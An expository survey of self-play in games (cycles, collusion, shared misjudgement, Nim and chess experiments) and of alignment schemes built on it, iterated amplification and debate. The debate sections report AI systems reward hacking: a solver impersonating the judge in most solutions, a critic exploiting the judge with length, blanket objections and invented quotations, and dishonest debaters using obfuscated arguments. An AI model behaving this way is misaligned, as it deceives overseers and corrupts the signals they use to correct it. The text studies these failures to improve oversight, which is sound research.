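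Suppose players A, B and C have ratings of 2, 1 and 0, and a cycle worth c points favours A over B, B over C and C over A. Then A beats B by 1 + c, B beats C by 1 + c, and A beats C by 2 − c. With c = 1, each player still beats everyone rated lower, although the cycle has moved one of A's three points of total margin from C to B. With c = 3, C beats A. Large differences in skill can therefore hide a cycle that becomes visible among players of similar strength.

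Self-play can make a player more exploitable when the game is purely cyclic. In the *disc game* of Balduzzi and colleagues, each player is a point on a disc, and player v scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against player w. The player at the centre ties with everyone. On a disc of radius 1, any other player's exploitability equals its distance from the centre. Suppose self-play updates a player by gradient steps against its current self, each a tenth as long as its distance from the centre. Every step is at right angles to the line from the centre, so the player circles about once every 63 steps and drifts slowly outwards. If it starts at a distance of 0.1, it reaches the edge after roughly 460 steps. By then its exploitability has risen tenfold, even though it beat its predecessor at every step.

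A theorem guarantees the split into two parts, but experiments can measure how large the cyclic part is among the players that training actually produces. The theorem requires a weighting over players, so the measured size depends on which players are included. For example, someone who has seen only rock and paper would reasonably conclude that paper is the best strategy.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic about the games people play for enjoyment. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, they argue that cycles are rare among the weakest strategies, extremely common among those of middling strength and rare again among the strongest, a distribution shaped like a spinning top. Self-play that starts with or reaches strong enough strategies should therefore encounter few cycles.

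"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has very long cycles of strategies at intermediate skill, in which each strategy beats the next. Each player can spend the opening placing stones in its own half of the board, in an order that encodes an identification number of about 1,000 bits. Once both have read the other's number, they look up the pair in a prearranged table, and the player assigned the loss resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use such strategies, and their existence is little evidence about strong play.

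The narrow top is a hypothesis that Czarnecki and colleagues tested on nine games. For eight of them, they generated around 1,000 players each, mostly by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs. They then found the equilibrium mixture, set aside its strategies as the top cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. The clusters were generally largest at intermediate strength. The exceptions were Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, where clusters kept growing with strength, and a simplified form of poker, which showed a similar pattern.

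This evidence is thin for full-sized Go, because the boards were 3×3 and 4×4. The ninth game, StarCraft II, used agents from a single training system, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape may reflect that system more than the game. The search programs also did not include a player trained to beat one particular strong opponent. A weak player that beats a very strong one would count against the hypothesis, and Wang and colleagues cite their own adversary as an example, since it beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs. If the same clustering method were applied only to KataGo, the adversary and an amateur who beats the adversary, it would put all three in one cluster.

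Czarnecki and colleagues could reply that KataGo is still far from perfect play. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so a perfect player needs no randomness and cannot lose a pair of games with the sides swapped. Non-transitive cycles must therefore eventually become rarer as play approaches perfection. This defence is sound, but it makes the hypothesis much less reassuring about existing programs.

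### Mutual play that teaches neither side

Self-play can also stop improving without cycling. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) explains how this happens, as part of its account of why a very simple learner became good at backgammon. It describes training as a second game, the *meta-game of learning*, in which a teacher gains by exposing the student's weaknesses and the student gains by avoiding correction. In self-play, one program or two near-copies fill both roles, and they can settle into play that earns each of them an acceptable reward and exposes no weaknesses. Pollack and Blair call these outcomes "mediocre stable states". They are Nash equilibria of the meta-game, even though the play may be far from an equilibrium of the game itself.

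Repeated draws are the simplest case. Suppose two chess programs have learned a safe drawing line, and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A program that leaves this line enters positions it has rarely practised, where it wins 30% of games and loses 40%, for an average score of −0.1. Training pushes it back to the draw, so neither program gets the practice that might make the sharper line a winning one.

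Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, explain how self-play affects the choice between two styles of play, X and Y. If only the first player can steer the game into X, training tends to correct itself, because the second player gets better at X and makes it a less attractive choice. If both can steer, the first player's skill at X leads it to choose X, which gives the second player practice at X until it chooses X too, and Y drops out of training. They call this *collusion*, but it requires no intention or communication, only ordinary updates that reward what worked. Two programs can even take turns throwing games to each other.

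Backgammon makes these arrangements difficult because it has no draws and games are hard to lose on purpose. The dice carry games into positions that neither side would have chosen, and a late roll can reverse an apparently decided game. Blair and Pollack doubt that adding randomness to just any game would have the same effect, since the randomness has to change what is rewarded in the meta-game.

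The teacher's reward also matters. A reward that rises with the student's success favors easy questions, and one that rises with the student's failure favors impossible ones. Absolute Zero avoids these two most obvious problems because its proposer gets no reward when the solver always succeeds or always fails. But the proposer could still keep generating questions about whether some enormous number is odd or even. A solver that can only guess would be right half the time, so the proposer would keep getting a reward of about 0.5 while the solver learned nothing.

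Collusion is easy to confuse with cycling and with a *shared misjudgement*, in which both sides assign the same wrong value to a position or an answer. Suppose an evaluator scores rock-paper-scissors correctly except that it awards paper the win over scissors. Paper now appears to beat both alternatives, so even fictitious play settles permanently on paper. The exploitability of this strategy is 0 according to the evaluator but 1 under the real rules. The players are neither cycling nor avoiding difficult games, and playing scissors more often wouldn't help, because the evaluator would record every win over paper as a loss.

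| Failure | What happens in training | A test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | New versions beat the last one but lose to older ones | Matches against all saved versions |
| Collusion | Both sides are rewarded for a narrow range of play | Games that start outside that range |
| Shared misjudgement | Both sides act on the same wrong value | True results, or an opponent without the error |

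Beating saved versions of itself is weak evidence that a program is free of the other failures, since those versions may share its narrow experience and wrong value estimates. Collusion also lets misjudgements persist, because if neither side plays a certain style, no game results can correct errors about it.

### What a population of opponents can add

Training against a varied population should help with cycling for the same reason that fictitious play does. A player facing rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers gains nothing by switching to any one of them. Balduzzi and colleagues compare populations by how well each does when it plays its best mixture of members. They prove that adding members never makes a population do worse by this measure, because the mixture can leave the new members out.

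Czarnecki and colleagues prove a stronger result for their clusters. If the training population contains every strategy in a cluster, any new strategy that beats all of them must belong to a higher cluster. In their simulations, learners with small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost all the games people play. In the disc game, no population size was enough. Designers can't look up the critical size for a real game, because finding it would require working through the entire game tree.

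Each of these results depends on which strategies the population covers, and the population's size doesn't reliably indicate this. The essay *The challenge of accurate evaluation* notes that opponents that merely change over time don't guarantee overall progress. Benford and Lehre observe that most methods for finding an equilibrium work through every available action, which is infeasible in large games. They add that methods that sample opponents lack many of the same guarantees.

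If all the networks in a population share an architecture, they can only play strategies that architecture can represent. If none of them can represent scissors, none can beat paper, and adding more networks of the same design won't change that. A shared training history also limits what the population can test, because its members tend to miss the same refutations. Suppose each of ten opponents has a 90% chance of missing a certain refutation. If they learned independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 35%, but if they are near-copies from one training run, it stays close to 90%.

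A shared evaluator is even harder to overcome, because it can cancel the benefit of opponents that really differ. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) distinguishes a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. A population scored by one faulty evaluator can improve only its perceived performance. If a member plays scissors against paper and the evaluator records a loss, training will remove that member from the population.

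## Arguments about self-play as a way to align AI: amplification and debate

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. One difficulty is that people may not be able to judge a capable system's work, such as a design for a city's transit network, well enough to train it. Two proposals address this with training loops that resemble self-play. In *iterated amplification*, a person working with copies of a model produces better answers than the model does alone, and the model learns to imitate those answers. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue before a judge. Neither proposal can use the rules of a game to score results, so both need a way to keep the loop from spreading its own errors.

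### One cycle of iterated amplification

In the 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a training method modeled on AlphaGo Zero. Like its successor AlphaZero, this Go program learned to imitate the results of its own tree search. His method would replace tree search with other ways of calling a model many times, such as splitting a question into parts. Christiano hoped that this could make a model more capable without changing what it was trying to do.

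Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei built a working version of amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person, H, breaks a question into subquestions. Copies of the model, X, answer these, and H combines the results. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H's decisions, which saves human labour. H′ and the copies of X then answer many more questions together, and X learns to give the same answers in a single step. In the next cycle, the improved X answers the subquestions. X starts out answering at random, so it first learns to answer questions that H can answer unaided, then slightly harder ones.

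In one test task, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the goal is to find where an item ends up after k applications of the table. To find the result of four applications, H asks X where two applications lead, then asks where two more lead from there.

Suppose X wrongly answers that two applications take item 5 to item 9. H combines the subanswers correctly but starts the second two applications from the wrong item, so the result for four applications is almost certainly wrong. X learns to reproduce that result, which is then used to answer the question about eight applications. Errors can also arise when H chooses a bad subquestion, when H′ imitates H badly, or when X fails to learn a correct answer. The table is an outside source of correct answers, but only for questions about a single application, which it always answers correctly.

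Christiano and colleagues tried five such tasks, with a short program in place of the person. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. Accuracy dropped slightly with each extra layer of subquestions, but the loop kept replacing its old training answers, so improvements in the lower layers could spread upwards. The tasks became harder whenever X matched at least 85% of its training answers, a threshold that measures agreement with the loop rather than correctness. The method therefore works when the simplest answers and the decomposition are both right. The tasks did not test whether people can break up real problems this reliably.

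### How errors add up, and when voting helps

Errors can compound quickly if training does not remove them. Suppose each round of imitation introduces an error in 1% of the answers that X should have learned correctly. Two applications of the table need only exact lookups, so X is right 99% of the time. Each further doubling needs two correct subanswers from X, so an accuracy of q becomes 0.99q². For 32 applications, all 31 imitated answers (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) must be right, and accuracy falls to 0.99³¹, or about 73%.

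A simple way to make X more reliable is to ask three copies of it each subquestion and use the answer that at least two of them give. If the copies err independently, two or more are wrong on about 0.03% of subquestions. The table assumes that two wrong copies always outvote a right one, and that X learns any wrong answer that wins the vote.

| Applications of the table | No vote | Vote of three, independent errors | Vote of three, half the errors shared |
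|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 93.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| 16 | 86.0% | 98.6% | 92.2% |
| 32 | 73.2% | 98.1% | 85.0% |

In the last column, half of the new errors are shared by every copy. Voting can't remove these, so even a thousand copies would raise the final figure only from 85.0% to 85.2%. If the copies shared all their errors, voting would change nothing and accuracy would again fall to 73%.

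The copies are likely to share errors because they are the same network. Voting can make those errors more frequent. If X gives the same wrong answer in 60% of samples, a majority vote of three returns it 65% of the time, and a very large vote returns it almost always. Training on those votes produces the sharpening that He and colleagues' theorem describes.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

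In 2018 MIRI, a research institute that works on AI alignment, published a critique of Christiano's approach by its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky argued that the comparison with AlphaGo leaves out the exact score at the end of the search, which keeps the program on course. He imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. A second network learns to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, then runs for another 200, and so on. Without an outside score, this process leads only to whatever output the original network would eventually have settled on, which may be mediocre.

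Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky was more sceptical, partly because in the plan he knew of, each person worked for only a day. In the comments on the essay's 2019 republication, Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. Even a game of random moves has a winner, but a chain of bad subanswers produces no comparable signal.

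Yudkowsky objected that errors could compound. X copies a person imperfectly, groups of these copies produce the next answers, and X then copies the groups imperfectly. He asked how quickly the person's good intentions would degrade. A copy that was exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that merely passed for human could have any flaw that people can't detect. It might write a program that solves a Rubik's cube and also secretly transmits phone signals.

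Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on perfect imitation. He expected the copies to make many mistakes, and he wanted to ensure that the mistakes made the system less competent without directing it towards harmful ends. This required two further methods. One was *informed oversight*, in which a more capable overseer with access to a model's internal workings looks for hidden side effects. The other was a way to make models reliable even in the worst case. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

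His distinction matters for the table above, which counts every error equally. Scattered mistakes would make a system less useful, and people might notice the poor results. A consistent tendency, such as telling questioners what they want to hear, would be more dangerous because it could persist through every round and make the answers more appealing. The table-lookup experiments can't show which kind of error would dominate.

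The exchange also covered a reliability method that needs only one honest model instead of a majority. It would train a million varied predictors of human behaviour and check their disagreements against a real person. Yudkowsky calculated that this could take an enormous amount of human work. A dishonest predictor might assign a one-in-a-million probability to a harmful message at each opportunity and otherwise predict accurately. A million human samples would then shift the odds against it by a factor of only about 2.7, and reaching 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million samples, each a day's work.

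Christiano thought that better mathematics could cut this to a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about training so many predictors implicitly within one system, and preferred to work on verification and on making models' reasoning transparent. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, and considered even a tenfold one almost hopeless.

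### Why a debate might favour the truth

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having an opponent search for errors. Two agents see a question, give their answers and take turns making statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so the agents can train by self-play.

Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the opponent needs to find only one false part of the liar's claim. Suppose a debater gives a false total for 1,024 numbers. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent challenges that one. After ten splits, the judge only has to check one number. With perfect debaters, this kind of argument lets a judge with limited computing power settle questions far beyond its own ability.

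If it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. Irving and colleagues say that whether this claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. It also requires a judge who recognises a successful refutation, because the judge's verdict determines the payoff. If the judge prefers confident language, the equilibrium strategies will favour confident language.

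Suppose one agent solves a problem and another criticises the solution, earning 1 point whenever the judge rejects it. With an honest critic, the judge rejects 80% of wrong solutions and 10% of right ones. If the critic invents objections, these figures rise to 90% and 60%. When half the solutions are right, inventing objections raises the critic's average reward from 0.45 to 0.75 and lowers the judge's accuracy from 85% to 65%. The judge now accepts 40% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so being right still raises the solver's chance of acceptance, but by 30 percentage points instead of 70. The solver can therefore keep improving while the judge becomes less accurate.

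### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The example of the 1,024 numbers works because the opponent can tell which half is wrong. A dishonest debater can instead give an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument whose flaw is hard for either side to locate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the opponent may then do no better than guess.

If one of an argument's 100 steps is false, challenging a step at random finds it 1% of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the original scheme could treat an argument as proven if the opponent failed to refute it. The false argument would then win 99% of the time. A judge who rejected every long argument would also reject sound ones. Michael and colleagues instead let judges report low confidence, which limits the damage but leaves some questions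 unanswered.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a remedy. According to Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), a prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim that is easy to check.

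In the 100-step example, the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. It can give each step a probability of 99%, and the prover has no obvious mistake to exploit if it can't locate the false step either. If the conclusion needs all 100 steps, these probabilities give it little support. An honest prover with an equally fragile argument would also get little support for its conclusion, so the theory requires arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities change slightly. It also assumes that the estimator learns to respond well to the prover's strategy.

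Guan and Hou trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play these roles on reading-comprehension questions. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. A simpler explanation is that the models were too weak and the training too short. The arguments were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

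### Training debaters by self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from training of this kind. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions about a short story, one assigned the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater was rewarded according to the judge's confidence in its side, and the training did not use labels showing which answer was correct.

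The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on debates between the fully trained models than on debates between the same models before self-play. Its accuracy on debates averaged 77% across training checkpoints, compared with 68% when it heard a single model arguing for one side. Training that single model to be more persuasive didn't make the judge more accurate.

Refutation contributed surprisingly little to this result. The judge's accuracy was 75% when the arguments for both sides came from models that never saw each other's case. The use of evidence did change during debate training, with the number of quoted words rising by 96%. Real quotations give the judge outside information, so these debates had some grounding that an argument about an unverifiable question would lack.

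Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a harder test with a more capable model. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved mathematics problems and played the critic, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution by voting eight times. The solver earned the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earned the rest. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

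Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. Taking eight votes from the same judge did not prevent this, because all eight shared the same weakness. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. It gave the solver higher rewards as training went on, but its verdicts agreed steadily less with the correct answers, and the solver's accuracy fell after an early peak.

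With a critic, the judge's agreement with the correct answers held steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly. The gain of about two points is small, but the solver also stayed near its peak, which matters when nobody has the correct answers needed to decide when to stop training. Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one, which suggests that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

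The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. It learned to attack nearly everything, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because only rejections earned reward. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage in that case, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, training by debate will probably end in the critic fooling the judge. They also cite concurrent work in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge.

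A critic is useful only if it has knowledge the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate improved a weak judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and tasks and gave no benefit in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

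The kind of judge also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had untrained copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after, a real improvement but still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

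Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three to seven judges. Weighting votes by confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain, even with more judges. When copies of the same AI model discussed a case, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

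## Experiments in small and solved games

For a few games, mathematics or exhaustive computation has established who wins from every position, so researchers can check every move a self-taught program makes. Researchers tested the early self-play programs less reliably, against opponents such as humans or a fixed program, but they already encountered several of the problems that the theory describes.

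### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s scored a position by measuring 16 features of the board, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. After each move, it compared its score for the previous position with the score that look-ahead now produced, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. The weight of one further feature, the program's advantage in pieces, stayed fixed throughout learning.

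Samuel regarded this fixed weight as part of the definition of the task, and nothing in the training loop could have revealed a wrong sign. He noted in his 1959 account that reversing the sign would make the program play give-away checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and that learning would only make it better at that game.

The fixed weight also made it harder for the program to end up giving every position the same score, though the other weights could still shift to cancel the piece advantage.

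The weight updates included no separate reward for winning, but game results did affect the weights in a coarser way. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights for the whole game and copied Alpha's if Alpha won. The program stopped unfinished games after 70 moves and estimated which side was ahead. After Alpha had lost about three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that its learning had gone wrong.

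Samuel needed drastic steps such as zeroing the largest weight because long runs of self-play sometimes made the program worse. He thought it was getting stuck at settings where any small change made play even worse. The weights may instead have come to agree with look-ahead while having little to do with winning. Zeroing the largest weight would disturb the program in either case, so its recovery doesn't show which explanation is right. Samuel could also restore an earlier version by hand.

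Opponents' blunders also distorted the program's learning. A blunder improved Alpha's position, and the update then adjusted as though Alpha had scored its earlier position too low. Samuel's revised version made smaller corrections when the score rose than when it fell. It also changed its features less often, and Beta now copied Alpha only after Alpha had won a majority of games.

In its first 28 games, the original version of Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and the revised version won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Those figures only compare Alpha with Beta, but fairly good amateurs also played the original version and found it "tricky but beatable". Samuel warned that he had run too few games to establish that the learning was stable.

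### Backgammon and chess programs of the 1990s

The evaluator in Tesauro's TD-Gammon was more firmly grounded, because its reward came from real wins. The first version began with random weights and no strategic knowledge. Through self-play alone, it matched the best earlier backgammon programs after about 300,000 games, including one that had learned from a large collection of expert moves. Version 3.0, trained on 1.5 million games, finished six points ahead of a world-class player over 20 games. Self-play doesn't account for all of this later success, because later versions also used features designed by experts and looked further ahead.

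Pollack and Blair asked how much of that success depended on the learning method. They replaced it with *hill-climbing*, about the simplest method possible. Their network had 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. In each round, they added a little random noise to the current champion's weights to create a challenger, which then played four games against the champion. If the challenger won at least three, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

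After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences. In some stretches of training, including one that began around round 20,000, the champion's results against PUBEVAL got worse. A researcher who watched only the internal contests would have seen steady improvement, because challengers succeeded more often as training went on.

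The main cause was probably luck with the dice. If every game were a fair coin toss, a challenger no better than the champion would have a 31% chance of winning at least three out of four. Pollack and Blair later required five wins out of six, which lowers the chance to 11%, and then seven out of eight, which lowers it to 3.5%. When they repeated the experiment ten times with the same fixed schedule for raising the standard, only one player became competitive, but all ten did when they raised it each time challengers began to succeed too often.

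They also trained players against fixed opponents taken from rounds 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the original run. All three groups did worse against PUBEVAL than players trained against themselves by a comparable method. The weak opponent soon became too easy, and the strong one was too hard at the start. Self-play kept the chance of winning near 50%.

Pollack and Blair credit the dice with much of this success. In games their network played against itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides' pieces could still obstruct each other. Almost every move could therefore affect the result, so the network had something to learn from. Their best players won about 45% of games against PUBEVAL, a level they believed roughly matched Tesauro's 1992 networks. Tesauro disagreed with some of their conclusions in a commentary in the same issue of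 the journal.

In chess, which has no dice, the program KnightCap learned much more from playing outside opponents than from playing itself. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver describe in *TDLeaf(λ)* how it started with sensible values for the pieces and a weight of zero for everything else. It then learned by playing on an internet chess server, where its rating rose from about 1650 to 2110 in 308 games. A second copy with the same starting values trained on 600 games against itself, and lost a 100-game match to the server-trained version by 89 points to 11.

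Baxter and colleagues point out that a deterministic program playing itself produces many nearly identical games, and that these did not much resemble games between people of the same strength. The server also supplied better opponents as KnightCap's rating rose. Good starting values for the pieces mattered too. When every piece began with the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1260 to 1540 after more than 1,000 games on the server.

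The match compared one training run of each kind, and 600 games is very few by later standards. At about the same time, Beal and Smith obtained sensible piece values from around 2,000 games of chess self-play in which the program chose some moves at random. AlphaZero later mastered chess entirely by self-play, with noise in its search and far more games. KnightCap's failure is therefore much stronger evidence against self-play without variety than against self-play in chess generally.

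### Nim, where a simple rule gives the right answer

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from a single heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. To find out who is winning, write each heap's size in binary and count the 1s in each column. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
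| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The player to move loses against perfect play exactly when every column has an even number of 1s. Here three columns are odd, so the player to move can win. The winning move reduces the last heap from nine stones (1001) to two (0010), which makes every column even. Any reply changes only one heap, so it makes at least one column odd, and the first player can then make every column even again. Every column is also even when the board is empty, so the first player takes the last stone.

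This rule is easy for people to apply but hard for a neural network to learn from examples. Changing one digit can reverse the answer, so positions that look almost alike often have opposite values. Hiding part of a Nim position can remove all information about who is winning, whereas seeing most of a chess position usually gives a fair idea.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps of 1, 3, 5 stones and so on. They rated each version against its predecessors and also compared its network with the exact rule. On seven heaps, the rating rose until about the 420th round of training and then levelled off, and the training losses also fell. Yet the policy's top-ranked move was right hardly more often than a random choice, and the value network predicted the winner correctly in only about half the positions.

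On five heaps, the value network was right 90% of the time. An evaluator that always answered "win" would score the same, because only 384 of the 3,840 possible positions are lost for the player to move. The network did not give a constant answer, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that it had learned the rule. The policy is better evidence, because on five heaps it clearly beat a random choice.

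The seven-heap result shows that a program can keep beating its predecessors while its evaluator remains unreliable. It does not meet the definition of amplification, because there is no evidence that the value network's errors grew. Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best result from the usual starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the right move in any legal position. With one heap of two stones and 100 heaps of one, a champion only has to learn to remove the heap of two first, while an expert has to work out in every later position whether the number of single stones is odd or even.

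In the example above, the program's policy and value network contradicted each other. The policy gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight stones from the last heap. That move loses because the opponent can reply by removing the heap of three. The value network rated it at −0.99, almost a certain loss. The search still had not found the winning move after more than four million simulations, although search should be able to resolve such a conflict. The published percentages imply that it tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all.

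Zhou and Riis blame the policy's misplaced confidence, but the value network was probably also at fault. It rated the policy's other main choices as losing, so if it had rated the position after the winning move highly, the search would have returned to that move many more times after the first visit. On a six-heap board the policy also favoured losing moves, but less strongly, and the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations.

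### Leela Chess Zero against perfect endgame play

Once few enough pieces remain on a chessboard, a computer can work backwards from every possible ending and record the result of perfect play. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used these records, called *endgame tablebases*, to test Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. They tested a weak network from the start of a training run and a strong one from much later, each with and without search. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

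Added together, their results for nine endings with three or four pieces cover 20.7 million positions.

| Player | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 2,062,448 | 10% |
| Weak network with 400 simulations | 171,949 | 0.8% |
| Strong network alone | 47,586 | 0.2% |
| Strong network with 400 simulations | 714 | 0.003% |

Without search, the strong network made fewer mistakes than the weak one in all nine endings. This is good evidence that self-play with real results can correct an evaluator across a large class of positions, even though most chess games never reach these endings.

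The remaining errors were concentrated in uncommon kinds of position. With a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws. The strong network on its own chose a losing move in 2% of these draws, but erred in only 0.15% of the winning positions. It also erred more often when the distance from checkmate was one that few positions share. This fits the theory that rare positions receive too little correction. However, Haque and colleagues measured how common the positions were in the tablebases, not in Leela's training games, so the link to training remains a conjecture.

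Some examples show how a wrong evaluation could spread to a policy that was right. In one pawn ending, the policy gave 35.6% to the winning pawn move and 34.8% to a king move that only draws. The value network rated the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105. With up to 1,600 simulations, search chose the king move, and it settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations.

If this position arose in training with AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move, search would probably favour the draw, and the policy would learn to abandon the winning move. Haque and colleagues did not follow the position through training, so it is unknown whether this happened or whether later games corrected it.

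In a chess position that Zhou and Riis built to imitate Nim, Leela had the opposite conflict, with a poor policy and an accurate value network. The policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, while the value network gave the right move a 90.3% chance of winning. Because the value was accurate, search quickly corrected the policy and found the right move almost immediately. With a poor evaluator, search can instead overrule a good policy.

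### Bad training targets or a rule the network cannot learn

A program that keeps misjudging positions may be learning from wrong targets, or its network may be unable to learn the right answer from any realistic amount of data. More grounding could help with wrong targets but wouldn't remove a limit of the network. Researchers can tell the two apart only by changing either the network or the targets and keeping the rest of the loop the same.

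For five-heap Nim, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for each position, and kept the same self-play training. The table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Self-play therefore produced targets good enough to learn most of the right moves, and much of the network's failure came from its difficulty in generalising. The table estimated values no better than the network did, so it is less clear that poor generalisation explains the evaluator's errors.

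They also invented a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps and can take stones only from them. The same kind of network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training, which shows that the program worked and could read the board. But the best strategy in this version is always to take one stone, which is simpler than Nim's rule in almost every respect, so the comparison doesn't show that odd and even counts caused the trouble.

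These controls cover only five heaps. If each round of training used 100 games of typical length, 500 rounds would visit each five-heap position about 130 times on average, but each seven-heap position only about once. With so little data, even a table might fail on seven heaps.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares two training methods on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses. The first method was ordinary self-play. The second used the same network, search and self-play, but added the best moves from an exact solver as training targets.

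The next table shows how often each version chose a move that was best according to the solver. The first two columns of results come from 60 complete games per version. The last two come from small samples of 34 to 56 positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Full games, self-play only | Full games, with solver's moves | Random positions, self-play only | Random positions, with solver's moves |
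|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 100% | 40% | 83% |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 59% | 77% |

The 10×11 Chomp result is the clearest. With ordinary self-play, the program's first move was wrong in all 60 games, but the same network played all 60 without a mistake when the solver's moves were added. It was therefore capable of learning the right moves for those games but had not learned them from ordinary self-play. Even with the solver's moves, it chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions, so it did not become an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense.

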